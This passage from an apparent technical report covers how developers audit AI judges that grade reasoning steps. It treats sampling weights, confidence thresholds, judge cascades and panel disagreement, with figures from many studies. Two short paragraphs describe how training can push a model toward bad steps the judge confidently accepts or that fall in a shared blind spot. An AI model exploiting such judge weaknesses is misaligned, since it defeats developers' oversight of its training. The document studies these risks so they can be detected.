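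Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested a different correction, which uses human labels only to estimate the judge's two error rates. They had eight language models grade one another's answers to exam questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and graded model. The correction needed fewer human labels than checking random answers directly in only 6 pairs, and in none on a second exam with images. One judge graded 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checks. This method does worse than the two-stage estimator because it doesn't directly use the human verdicts to estimate the overall rate.

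### Choosing which steps to check

So far, every step has had the same chance of a human check. A developer can instead give steps a higher chance where the judge seems likely to be wrong, then correct for the unequal chances with inverse-probability weighting. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses the same 1/p weight as the corrected reward, but p, the chance of a check, varies from step to step. A disagreement on a step with a 2 percent chance of a check counts 50 times, and one on a step with a 0.5 percent chance counts 200 times.

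The probability p of checking each step affects only the precision of the estimate. Let e be the probability that the judge is wrong about a step. When checks are rare, the judge's errors add variance in proportion to the average of e/p over all steps. For a fixed number of checks, that average is smallest when p is proportional to √e. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives the general rule, which is to audit in proportion to the square root of the expected squared error. The √e rule is the case where the judge's verdict is yes or no. Under it, a step with a 16 percent chance of a wrong verdict should be four times as likely to be checked as a step with a 1 percent chance.

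In the running example, the judge is wrong about 10 percent of the steps it rejects and 5 percent of those it accepts. Adjusting the audit rates to this difference would save only 1.4 percent of the checks. A signal that better predicts errors would save more. If half of the judge's 11,000 errors were in the tenth of steps with the lowest confidence scores, the best allocation would save about 20 percent. Out of 2,000 checks, that allocation would still assign only 500 to that tenth and 1,500 to the steps with higher scores.

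Kim's calculations give savings of similar size. When the judge's scores explained 80 percent of the variation in human scores for one group of items and 10 percent for another, auditing the groups at separate rates saved up to 12.9 percent of human labels. When the figures were 60 and 30 percent, the saving was barely above 2 percent. A poor allocation can add far more labels than a good one saves. In one of her examples, the best split needed 94 human labels, while a split that favoured the group the judge already graded well needed 195 for the same precision.

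Choi and colleagues found the same imbalance when they replayed audits on exam answers with known solutions. They sorted GPT-5.5's answers into bands by the model's stated confidence and drew 200 labels. A plain random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points. Taking equal numbers from each band raised the error to 4.56 points, because many checks went to bands that held few answers. Sampling each band in proportion to its size lowered it to 2.46, and the best possible allocation lowered it to 2.41. Most of the improvement over random sampling therefore came from covering the bands in proportion, and almost none came from targeting the uncertain ones.

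More elaborate methods use human labels as they come in to decide where to send the next checks. Gao and colleagues replayed theirs on 10,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers to estimate how often one model's preferences matched people's. Their method needed about 870 human labels to reach a chosen precision, 21 percent fewer than the 1,100 needed by the best competing method. That method also targeted its checks, so this figure does not measure the gain over uniform sampling.

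A simulation in the same paper addresses that question more directly. With everything else held fixed, the learned rule needed 10.4 percent fewer labels than uniform checks. Checking where the judges were unsure did about as well as checking uniformly, and checking where they disagreed did markedly worse. In that simulation, though, the feature that made some human labels hard to predict had almost no effect on the judges' scores, so the judges' uncertainty and disagreement could do little to identify those labels. How the researchers combined the labels mattered more than where they sent the checks. With uniform checks in both cases, their estimator needed 36.4 percent fewer labels than a standard prediction-powered one.

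Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, cast more doubt on targeting. They reran Zrnic and Candès's code on an election survey. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the code's default, which gave equal weight to uniform sampling and to a rule based on the prediction model's uncertainty. Across three real datasets and a synthetic one, the two approaches performed about equally. They also analysed rules that set the audit rate from past items without looking at the current one, and found that the best such rule approaches a constant rate. This result doesn't apply to a rule that looks at the current step, so a good confidence signal could still help.

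The signal's quality explains much of the disagreement. When Li and colleagues trained a prediction model on very little data, its uncertainty scores were poor, and targeted sampling did worse than uniform sampling. Their remedy, mixing the two according to how well the scores predict errors, beat both.

Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also found that audit rates strictly proportional to uncertainty are fragile when the scores are noisy. They instead learned a smooth curve that maps uncertainty to audit rate. On chest X-rays, their labels were as informative as nearly three times as many labels would otherwise have been, although part of that gain came simply from using the model's predictions. They compared heart disease in patients above and below 40, and predictions for the younger group were likely to be worse.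 A developer who compares a judge's errors on common and rare kinds of problem faces a similar task.

None of these comparisons used reasoning steps. Surveys, X-rays and exam answers can be sampled one at a time, but a reviewer who checks a late step has to read most of the solution anyway. It would often make more sense to assign a sampling probability to each solution and have people grade every step of the ones selected. Until a developer has tested a confidence signal on its own judge, uniform sampling is safer because it doesn't rely on a signal that may be bad, and in the cases above it forgoes a saving of perhaps 10 or 20 percent of the labels at most.

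### Steps with little or no chance of a check

Targeting is most dangerous when the judge is confident and wrong. Suppose the judge makes 11,000 errors, and 1,000 of them are on steps that look so safe that each has only a 0.01 percent chance of being checked. There is a 90 percent chance that people check none of those 1,000, which makes the estimated error rate too low and its confidence interval misleadingly narrow. If they do check one, it counts as 10,000 errors and pushes the estimate far too high. Those 1,000 errors add about nine times as much variance to the estimate as all 11,000 would if people checked every step with a uniform 1 percent chance.

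The usual protection is to give every step a minimum chance of being checked, as the methods of Gao and colleagues and of Sfyraki and Wang do. A simple version chooses half the checks uniformly at random and targets the other half. Each step then has at least half the chance of being checked that it would have under uniform sampling, so the judge's errors can add at most about twice as much variance.

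If some steps have no chance of being selected for a human check, weighting cannot correct the estimate, so escalated steps alone are not enough to evaluate the judge. Choi and colleagues connect this problem to verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983 for medical tests whose results doctors confirm in only some patients.

Choi and colleagues also give a formula for the range of error rates that are possible when some items go unchecked. Suppose the developer escalates the 9,000 least confident of the 180,000 accepted steps, and people reject 3,000 of them. Nobody has checked the other 171,000. From these labels alone, the share of accepted steps that are bad could be anything from 1.7 percent, if all the unchecked steps are good, to 96.7 percent, if all of them are bad. Reviewing the escalated steps more carefully would not narrow that range.

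Checking a small random sample of the steps that were not escalated lets a developer put an upper limit on how many bad steps the judge accepted. Suppose the judge accepts 180,000 steps, and people review 9,000 escalated ones and reject 3,000. If they also check 300 of the other 171,000 at random and find nothing wrong, the developer can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1,700 of those 171,000 are bad. Adding the 3,000 rejected steps gives an upper limit of about 4,700, or 2.6 percent of the steps the judge accepted. At one minute per step, reviewing the escalated steps takes 150 hours, and the random checks take five.

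## Tests of sending low-confidence verdicts to people

A developer who escalates low-confidence verdicts has to choose the confidence threshold below which a verdict goes to a person. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) showed how to set that threshold from a few hundred human labels, so that the judge agrees with people at a chosen rate on the verdicts that stand without review. They call this selective evaluation. Coverage is the share of verdicts that stand, and people would have to grade the rest.

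In the tests described here, researchers either left uncertain cases ungraded or passed them to another model, so the results show how many cases would reach people but not how well people would grade them.

### Setting the threshold

The judge gives each item a verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1. People then label a calibration set, a random sample of the kind of items the judge will grade. For each possible confidence threshold, the developer takes the calibration items that score at or above it and counts how often the judge's verdict differs from the human label.

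A low count of disagreements may be luck, so the developer calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. This is the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still occur with probability δ. The developer starts at the strictest threshold, lowers it in fixed steps, and stops when the upper limit first exceeds the tolerated disagreement rate, α. The developer then uses the last threshold that passed. The table shows an invented example in which α and δ are both 10 percent.

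| Confidence at least | Calibration items | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 8.8% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| 0.90 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 10.8% |

The developer would use a threshold of 0.95. The observed disagreement rate at 0.90 is only 5 percent, but 60 items are too few to rule out a true rate above 10 percent. Ruling that out takes 65 items if there are three disagreements and 22 if there are none, so the search has to begin at a threshold that at least 22 calibration items reach.

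Trying many thresholds would normally raise the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Here the order is fixed and the search ends at the first failure. A bad threshold can be chosen only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the probability of that is at most δ. The guarantee is

P[ P(judge agrees with people | c ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where λ is the chosen threshold. The inner probability is over new items and the outer one is over possible calibration sets. In the example, at least 90 percent of calibration sets would lead to a threshold above which the judge agrees with people at least 90 percent of the time.

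A 90 percent agreement target is too weak for a judge that supplies rewards. The judge in the running example would meet it without escalating anything, even though it accepts a third of the bad steps. To limit false acceptances, the developer must calibrate on accepted steps alone and tolerate far fewer errors. If α is 1 percent, a threshold passes only with at least 230 accepted steps and no errors, or at least 388 accepted steps and one error.

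### The summary-grading test

Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries for which several people had already picked the better one. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew 500 pairs at random for calibration and measured agreement on other pairs. The target was 90 percent agreement, with δ at 10 percent.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every GPT-4 Turbo verdict | 100% | 0% |
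| Accept GPT-4 Turbo when its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Use the lowest threshold with under 10% observed disagreement, GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Full method | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Taking the judge's confidence at face value missed the target more often than it met it. Choosing a threshold by the observed disagreement rate also missed more often than not, even though it used the same human labels as the full method. The full method met the target almost twice as often as the observed-rate method, with coverage only two points lower.

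The full method also used three judges in sequence, starting with Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model. Pairs on which its confidence was too low went to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and those still unresolved went to GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers calibrated each judge on the pairs that the earlier judges had sent on. They gave each judge a third of δ so that the guarantee would hold for the whole cascade, so each needs 33 calibration items without a disagreement, compared with 22 for a single judge. The two cheaper models settled more than half of the covered pairs, which saved model fees.

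People would have to grade the 44.3 percent of pairs that no judge was confident enough to settle. The same share of the 200,000 step verdicts would be 88,600, which would take about 1,480 hours at one minute each, compared with 3,300 for a full review. Even if people made no mistakes, up to 5.6 percent of all the verdicts could still be wrong, because the target allows errors in 10 percent of those the judges settle.

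The uncertain cases are also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts on each of 600 pairs of chatbot answers. On average, 90.2 percent of annotators sided with the majority when the AI judges were confident, and 81.5 percent when the AI judges were not. One reviewer's verdict is therefore a less reliable guide to what most people would decide on escalated cases than on other cases.

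### Ways to measure confidence

A poor confidence score lowers coverage but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The simplest score is the token probability, the probability the judge assigns to the word that expresses its verdict. A developer can also prompt the judge to output its confidence as a number.

Jung and colleagues introduced a third measure of confidence, simulated annotators. They showed the judge five choices made by one human annotator and asked it to predict that person's choice on a new pair. They repeated this for five annotators and averaged the probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low.

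The next table gives each measure's calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between the judge's confidence and its rate of agreement with people.

| Measure | GPT-4 Turbo, chat answers | GPT-4 Turbo, summaries | Mistral-7B, chat answers | Mistral-7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 21.7 | 19.6 | 37.4 | 30.6 |
| Stated confidence | 21.5 | 19.4 | 41.4 | 33.5 |
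| Simulated annotators | 9.5 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 10.3 |

Much of the improvement seems to come from averaging over several prompts and less from imitating particular people. When the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with coin flips, GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error was still only 11.3 points on chat answers and 7.9 on summaries.

Escalation needs confidence scores that tend to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, and a low calibration error doesn't guarantee this. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time and always reports 80 percent confidence has no calibration error, but its scores can't be used to choose which verdicts to send to people. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured how often a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one. Across four judges and three sets of answer pairs, the rate was 45 to 50 percent for stated confidence, which is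 no better than chance, and 66 to 80 percent for token probability.

The researchers ran the same tests on two of the judges using simulated annotators, which reached only 59 to 69 percent. They used a coarser version of the measure that counts votes among five simulated annotators, so it has only three possible values.

The researchers' own measure, which averages the judge's probabilities from comparing the two answers in both orders, reached 69 to 82 percent. If the judge prefers whichever answer comes first, the average is near 50 percent and the verdict goes to review. A judge that grades a single step has no second answer to swap, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

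### More coverage from a looser rule

SCOPE also has a looser rule for choosing the threshold. Each correct verdict above the threshold adds α points, and each error subtracts 1 − α. A threshold passes if the total is at least 1, and the developer uses the lowest one that passes. With α at 10 percent, a threshold needs at least 10 calibration items above it if there are no errors, 20 if there is one, or 40 if there are three. SCOPE would therefore accept the 0.90 threshold that failed in the earlier example.

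On MT-Bench, a set of human-graded chatbot answers, SCOPE covered 25 to 54 percent of pairs at a tolerance of 10 percent. Jung and colleagues' method covered 17 to 23 percent, partly because it used the coarse version of simulated annotators.

SCOPE has higher coverage but a weaker guarantee. It aims to keep the error rate below α on average over many calibration sets, so a developer with only one set may well get an error rate above α. With one specialised judge, the error rate on MT-Bench averaged 9.8 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so it probably exceeded 10 percent in nearly half the runs.

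Even the average guarantee is too strong as stated. Suppose a judge is right half the time and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. In about one calibration set in 1,000, its ten most confident verdicts are all correct by luck, and the rule sets a threshold. Verdicts are therefore rarely accepted, but when they are, the error rate is 50 percent, not the tolerated 10 percent. In the standard tests, where confidence was related to correctness, the measured averages stayed below the tolerance.

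SCOPE also shows how much selective judging depends on clean human labels. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the calibration labels at random, coverage on MT-Bench fell from 25–55 percent to 2–14 percent. With those labels, even a perfect judge would appear wrong 10 percent of the time. Annotators often disagree about reasoning steps, so a step judge could have the same problem. Random mistakes at least make the threshold stricter, but if the annotators and the judge tend to miss the same errors, calibration will overstate the judge's accuracy.

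### More evidence or a stronger judge first

Some uncertain verdicts can be settled without a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had judges grade answers to factual questions. A judge whose confidence fell below a threshold received the top three results of a web search and graded the answer again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. An answer would go to human review only if the judge's confidence fell below both thresholds, but the researchers did not carry out that review.

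At a tolerance of 20 percent, the second attempt raised one judge's coverage from 7 to 82 percent on a set of search-engine questions and from 5 to 74 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Most of the gain on HotpotQA seems to have come from the change of prompt, although the researchers credit the retrieved evidence. When they used the second prompt but left the space for search results empty, coverage still reached 57 percent. Asking the judge whether its first verdict was correct raised coverage only to 7 percent.

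The guarantee also requires the pair of thresholds to be fixed in advance, but the researchers tried every pair and kept the one with the highest coverage. When they corrected for that search, coverage fell from 74 to 30 percent on HotpotQA and from 82 to 5 percent on the search-engine questions. They describe the correction as very conservative, and error rates stayed below the tolerance on average without it. Another language model supplied the reference labels by comparing each answer with a known correct one, so the test measured agreement with an answer key, not with people.

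Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, passed uncertain cases to a stronger judge. Their first judge, JEV, is a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation. In a test on 1,610 pairs of answers, they sent a pair to GPT-6 when JEV's confidence was below 0.9, a threshold fixed beforehand. GPT-6 received 31.5 percent of the pairs, including 85 percent of those JEV had judged wrongly. The combination was right 93.4 percent of the time and cost 41 percent as much as GPT-6 alone, which was right 92.5 percent of the time.

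They then ran the system live on 570 pairs from two harder sets, where JEV alone was right 76.1 percent of the time. JEV and GPT-6 together were right 90.2 percent of the time, the same as GPT-6 alone, but only by escalating 74 percent of pairs to GPT-6. If people had replaced GPT-6, they would have had to grade about three-quarters of the pairs.

Li and colleagues also measured the risk of choosing a threshold from about 100 labels. Their goal was to lose no more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6. When they chose the threshold by the observed loss, about 45 percent of repeated draws missed that goal. When they required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points, about 5 percent missed it. The summary-grading test showed much the same pattern, and in both tests the safer rule required no extra labels.

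### Errors that an average can hide

The guarantee covers the average over all the verdicts that stand. Suppose 90,000 of these verdicts concern routine algebra and 10,000 concern geometry. If the judge is wrong on 5 percent of the algebra steps and 55 percent of the geometry steps, the overall error rate is 10 percent, which meets the target even though most of the geometry verdicts are wrong.

Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this. They used 96 pairs to choose one threshold for a cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6. Two-thirds of the pairs came from RewardBench, a broad set of chat, safety and reasoning questions, and the rest came from JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The cascade was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 alone on new RewardBench pairs but 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of item avoids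 this but requires more labels.

The exact upper limit also assumes that calibration items are independent. If errors cluster within solutions as strongly as in the earlier example of 20 answers per prompt, 500 labelled steps from 25 complete solutions provide only about as much information as 85 independent steps.

In Li and colleagues' test on 1,610 pairs, 15 percent of JEV's errors had confidence above the threshold, so they were not escalated. The error rate among confident verdicts also depended on writing style. At a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 1.5 percent of pairs when the better answer was more elaborately written, and on 7.9 percent when the worse answer was.

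Asking a second judge may not help with such errors. JEV had a confidence of 1 on 2,332 items, and both it and GPT-6 were right on 97.8 percent of them. The judges were either both right or both wrong on all but two of them. Some of the 50 or so shared errors are probably mistakes in the benchmark's labels, but both judges would miss any real errors. A random check of accepted verdicts could still find them.

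### Mathematics and reasoning

Selective judging covers much less when the judge has to reason its way to a verdict. JEV came within about two points of GPT-6 on tasks where the text itself showed the verdict, such as checking an answer against supplied evidence. It was 14.3 points behind on mathematics and 27.6 points behind on logic puzzles.

The closest test to step grading in this work used RewardBench's step-level mathematics pairs, where JEV was 6 points behind. The judge chose the better of two responses, which is easier than deciding whether a single step is sound because one of the two is known to be better. None of these experiments calibrated a threshold on individual step verdicts.

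Results on JudgeBench suggest how much human grading harder material might need. At a tolerance of 10 percent, SCOPE covered 2.3 percent of pairs with one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, and 11.4 percent with the larger Qwen2.5-14B. People would have had to grade nearly all the pairs because both judges were right only about 60 percent of the time.

GPT-6, a stronger judge, made 24 errors on 350 JudgeBench pairs. Li and colleagues report that a quarter of these errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, and that GPT-6 was wrong on 2 percent of its verdicts at that level. These figures imply 6 errors in about 300 confident verdicts. People would have had to grade only the remaining 50 or so pairs, or 14 percent. If these 300 verdicts were a fresh calibration set, Jung and colleagues' upper limit on the error rate would be about 3.5 percent. Even at 2 percent, about a third of 20-step solutions would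 get at least one wrong verdict if errors were independent.

### Calibration while a model is training

The guarantee assumes that new items resemble the calibration set. Badshah and colleagues state in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* that any change to the task, the judge or the model being graded breaks this assumption and requires recalibration. Reinforcement learning changes the model being graded at every update.

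Small differences between the answers used for calibration and those judged later may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. It still met each target in more than 90 percent of runs, although coverage at the 85 percent target was 55.4 percent, compared with 63.2 percent in their main test.

Larger differences between the calibration and test data can break the guarantee. *SCOPE* calibrated on RewardBench and tested on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where the judges made more mistakes, and the error rate reached 20.3 percent, above the 10 percent tolerance. Calibrating on harder material and testing on RewardBench produced error rates of 3.5 to 6.7 percent and more escalation than necessary.

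Neither test involved a model trained to win the judge's approval, which is a harder case. Escalation removes the reward only from bad steps that people see, so training favours bad steps that the judge accepts with high confidence. Suppose the judge confidently accepts 100,000 steps and 1 percent of them are bad. If training increases the number of bad steps tenfold and the number of good ones stays the same, 9.2 percent of confident acceptances will be bad. The number of escalated cases might not rise, so the developer could detect the change only by collecting new human labels on the model's current output.

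A calibration set of 500 steps takes about eight hours to label at one minute per step. A developer who recalibrated 100 times during a training run would need about 830 hours of labelling, plus the time people spend on the escalated steps.

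## Tests of using disagreement between judges to call in people

A developer can also find doubtful verdicts without a confidence score by having several AI judges grade the same step, or one judge grade it several times. A person decides when the verdicts differ. This works only if the judges make different mistakes, because when they all make the same one, they agree and nobody reviews the step.

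### What each rule lets through

With three judges, majority rule accepts a step if at least two of them accept it, and no person is involved. Under a unanimity rule, a verdict stands if all three judges agree, and a person decides every split. The strictest rule rejects a step if any judge objects. It needs no people, but it rejects a good step even when only one judge is mistaken.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs that experts had already graded. Each model had a correct solution to compare with. The experts passed 341 of the proofs. The published figures imply the following counts, if the person who decides the cases where the models disagree always matches the experts.

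| Rule | Proofs sent to a person | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 107 | 30 |
| Any single objection fails the proof | 0 | 45 | 76 |
| A person decides every split | 233 | 45 | 12 |

If people reviewed 23 percent of the proofs, they could pass most of the good ones that would fail under a rule rejecting any proof with a single objection. The review would catch no more bad proofs than that rule, because the 45 bad proofs the rule missed had passed all three judges. Those 45 were about one in seven of the unanimous passes.

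Repeated grading by one model gives some of the same benefit. On 200 of the proofs, one judge agreed with the experts 85.1 percent of the time in single runs and 88.8 percent when a proof had to pass three runs. Agreement was 90.2 percent when a proof had to pass three different models.

Majority voting helps little when flaws are hard to find. Suppose each check has a 30 percent chance of finding the flaw in a bad proof. A majority of three independent checks would catch only 22 percent of bad proofs, fewer than a single check, while rejecting a proof when any of the three finds a flaw would catch 66 percent. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this second rule. In the best version, a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. On the same 1,000 proofs,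 with only full marks counted as correct, GPT-5-mini caught 82 percent of bad proofs this way, up from about 66 percent with a single check, but the share of good proofs it passed fell from 92 to 85 percent. Majority voting over repeated checks gave almost the same results as a single check.

The researchers reviewed 20 of GPT-5's objections to proofs with full marks and found that 9 identified critical errors the human graders had missed, 9 identified minor ones and 2 were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. A developer who sent every objection to a person would therefore find mostly real errors with GPT-5 but waste most of the reviewers' time with Qwen3-30B.

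With a larger panel, the developer can require more than one objection. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on students' programs. Majority voting caught 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four models objected caught 30.9 percent and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number, and more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback still passed.

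Every rule also needs a way to handle missing verdicts. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open problem and required approval from three models. In 10 of 12 checks, one of the models returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the system recorded as a rejection. No proof could have passed those checks, and nothing alerted the operators. A split rule would have sent some of these cases to a mathematician when the software needed fixing. The panel was still useful, because in three checks one model approved a claimed solution that another rejected.

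### Why agreement can mislead

If three judges are each wrong on 10 percent of steps and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 percent of steps. If half of each judge's errors instead come from a blind spot that all three share, they are unanimously wrong on that 5 percent of steps, plus a few more by coincidence. The table applies both cases to the 200,000 verdicts in the running example.

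| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the judges split | 27% | 14% |
| Hours of human review | 900 | 474 |
| Steps on which all three are wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Steps wrong under majority vote | 2.8% | 5.8% |

The panel with the blind spot leaves about 10,000 wrong verdicts unreviewed, compared with 200 for the other panel. Yet it appears better, because its judges disagree half as often and it needs half the human time. As with a single judge's confident errors, training could make the problem worse by favouring steps that fall in the blind spot. A random check of 300 unanimous verdicts would reveal a shared blind spot, because it would find about 18 errors if there is one and probably none otherwise.

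If Grayzel's three judges had made their false acceptances independently, about 3 bad olympiad proofs would have passed all of them, but 45 did. Part of the excess comes from borderline cases. Experts had given 32 of those proofs 4 or 5 points out of 7, and the judges could not give a grade between 1 and 6.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the most common label among 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. If every disagreement had gone to people, they would have had to decide the other 681 pairs.

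Kohli summarised the overlap in the judges' errors with the design effect, the same correction that applies to steps from one solution. These errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges counted as only 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Choosing one judge from each family didn't help, and asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike. By the same measure, panels of ten people counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

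Agreement is more informative when wrong answers can differ. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), several models solved problems independently. They all gave the same wrong answer on none of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, 4 percent of olympiad problems and 14.3 percent of multiple-choice questions with ten options. A step verdict has only two options, so any two judges that are wrong about a step agree.

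Judges can also share a tendency to be lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges graded the same 50 medical answers. Measured against clinicians' grades, they made 54 errors that were too lenient and 11 that were too strict. A panel that includes the model under training has a further weakness, because models can miss their own errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a test in which 14 models missed an average of 64.5 percent of the errors in their own work but caught the same errors when they came from another source.

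### How many people a panel of 32 judges is worth

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared a panel of 32 models with the full range of human opinion. It used three sets of 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people. Two sets were about how one sentence relates to another, as in Kohli's test, and the third was about which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations.

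For each item, the researchers compared the share of judges who chose each label with the share of people who did. The panel's error, E, is the squared difference between these shares, summed over the labels and averaged over all items. If m people chosen at random label each item, their expected error is J/m, where J is the expected error of one person. For an item on which people divide 60, 30 and 10 percent, one person's expected error is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.54. The panel is equivalent to J/E people, because their expected error would also be E.

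| Items | People the 32 judges are worth | Limit with more such judges | Independent votes, by Kohli's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set (MNLI) | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Sentence pairs, second set (SNLI) | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Explanations (αNLI) | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

The panel included much newer models than Kohli's, so the overlap has not gone away as models have improved. A different panel of 32, judging whether online comments were toxic, was worth only 1.5 people.

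Another measure, based on how varied the judges' errors are, gave higher values, from 4.2 to 6.5 people. Judges can differ from one another in many ways and still be far from human opinion on average. The researchers caution that none of these figures is a general rate for replacing people. The figures concern short everyday texts, and an expert who checks a proof does a different job from a member of the public who interprets a sentence.

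Choosing judges for variety helped more than adding judges. The researchers started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two with less accurate models whose errors overlapped less. This raised the variety measure by 25 to 56 percent and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

### When judges lack knowledge and when people differ

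AI judges may disagree about a step because they can't reliably determine whether it is right, or because qualified people would also disagree about it. An expert's verdict settles the first kind of case, but in the second it mostly reflects which expert did the review.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, describes a way to separate the two using a single judge. The judge predicts what share of people would give each verdict. A statistical model, fitted to labels that people have already provided, estimates how many human labels that prediction is worth, then combines it with any labels the item already has. The total uncertainty about the next label is

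H(m) = E[H(p)] + I,

where p is the true division of human opinion, m is the combined estimate of it, and H is entropy, which is highest when opinion is evenly divided. The first term on the right is the expected disagreement among people, which more labels can't reduce. The second, I, is the judge's ignorance, measured by how much one more label would be expected to reveal about p.

Suppose the estimate for each of two steps is an even split, so both have the maximum total uncertainty of 1 bit. The first estimate rests on evidence equivalent to only 2 labels, and ignorance accounts for 0.28 bits of its uncertainty, compared with less than 0.01 bits for the second, which rests on evidence equivalent to 100 labels. A rule based on total uncertainty would treat the steps alike, even though an expert label would be useful only for the first.

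Lail tested the method with GPT-5.6 as the judge on 500 simulated three-sided dice, whose rolls stood in for human labels. Because the true odds were known, he could check the estimates of ignorance and disagreement separately. Estimated ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with the true spread of outcomes. Estimated disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with the true spread and −0.12 with the error.

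He then used 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each and sent the top-ranked tenth for one more round of labelling. Choosing pairs by estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, 83 percent more than the 8.2 removed by choosing them by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3. In the model's estimates, the judge's predictions were about equally trustworthy on every pair, each worth roughly five labels, so the ranking mostly followed the label counts.

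That limits how useful the result is for reasoning steps. Most steps in a training run have no human labels, and when every item has the same amount of evidence, ranking by ignorance gives nearly the same order as ranking by total uncertainty. The method would help only if it could also identify steps unfamiliar to the judge, and Lail's test on real human labels couldn't show whether it can.

The judges' written reasons can also help identify which cases to send to people. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had one model moderate 1,000 online comments under five different instructions, such as to focus on harm or on free expression. People disagreed most about the 127 comments on which the five versions gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. A rule that used both reasons and verdicts identified the most disputed comments better than one that used only the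 split in verdicts, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.59 against 0.50. The advantage disappeared when all five versions had the same instructions. The researchers note that people may disagree because a comment lacks context, and that their method can't distinguish this from a conflict of values.

### What to ask of the reviewers

Wawer and Chudziak would send people the cases on which people are likely to disagree, while Lail would avoid using expert labels on them. Both can be right, because steps that divide people need different work from steps that divide only the judges. A developer can find out which kind is more common by having three people independently grade a sample of steps on which the judges disagree. For 200 steps at one minute each, this takes ten hours of reviewer time in total. If the reviewers agree with one another, the judges probably lacked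 knowledge, and one expert ruling per step is enough. If the reviewers also disagree, a single ruling would hide their disagreement.

The remedy for disagreement is often a clearer standard. Grayzel had a stronger model regrade 40 proofs on which the unanimous-pass rule and the experts had disagreed. The model agreed with the experts on 22 and with the judges on 18. Each decision typically depended on one technical point, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A written rule on that point would settle every similar step, not just the one proof.

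Some disagreements will remain even with a clear rule, and the developer can record the range of opinion in those cases. In tests of the JEV judge, Li and colleagues let reviewers mark both answers as acceptable, neither as acceptable, or the case as impossible to determine. For a reasoning step, the reward could be the share of reviewers who accept it, such as 0.6 when six out of ten do. Reducing their verdicts to a single label distorts later tests of the judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which examined judges of code summaries and descriptions of code changes, found that when human raters disagree, comparing judges with pooled labels often makes the judges appear to match or surpass people.

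## Detecting drift between the judge and human standards

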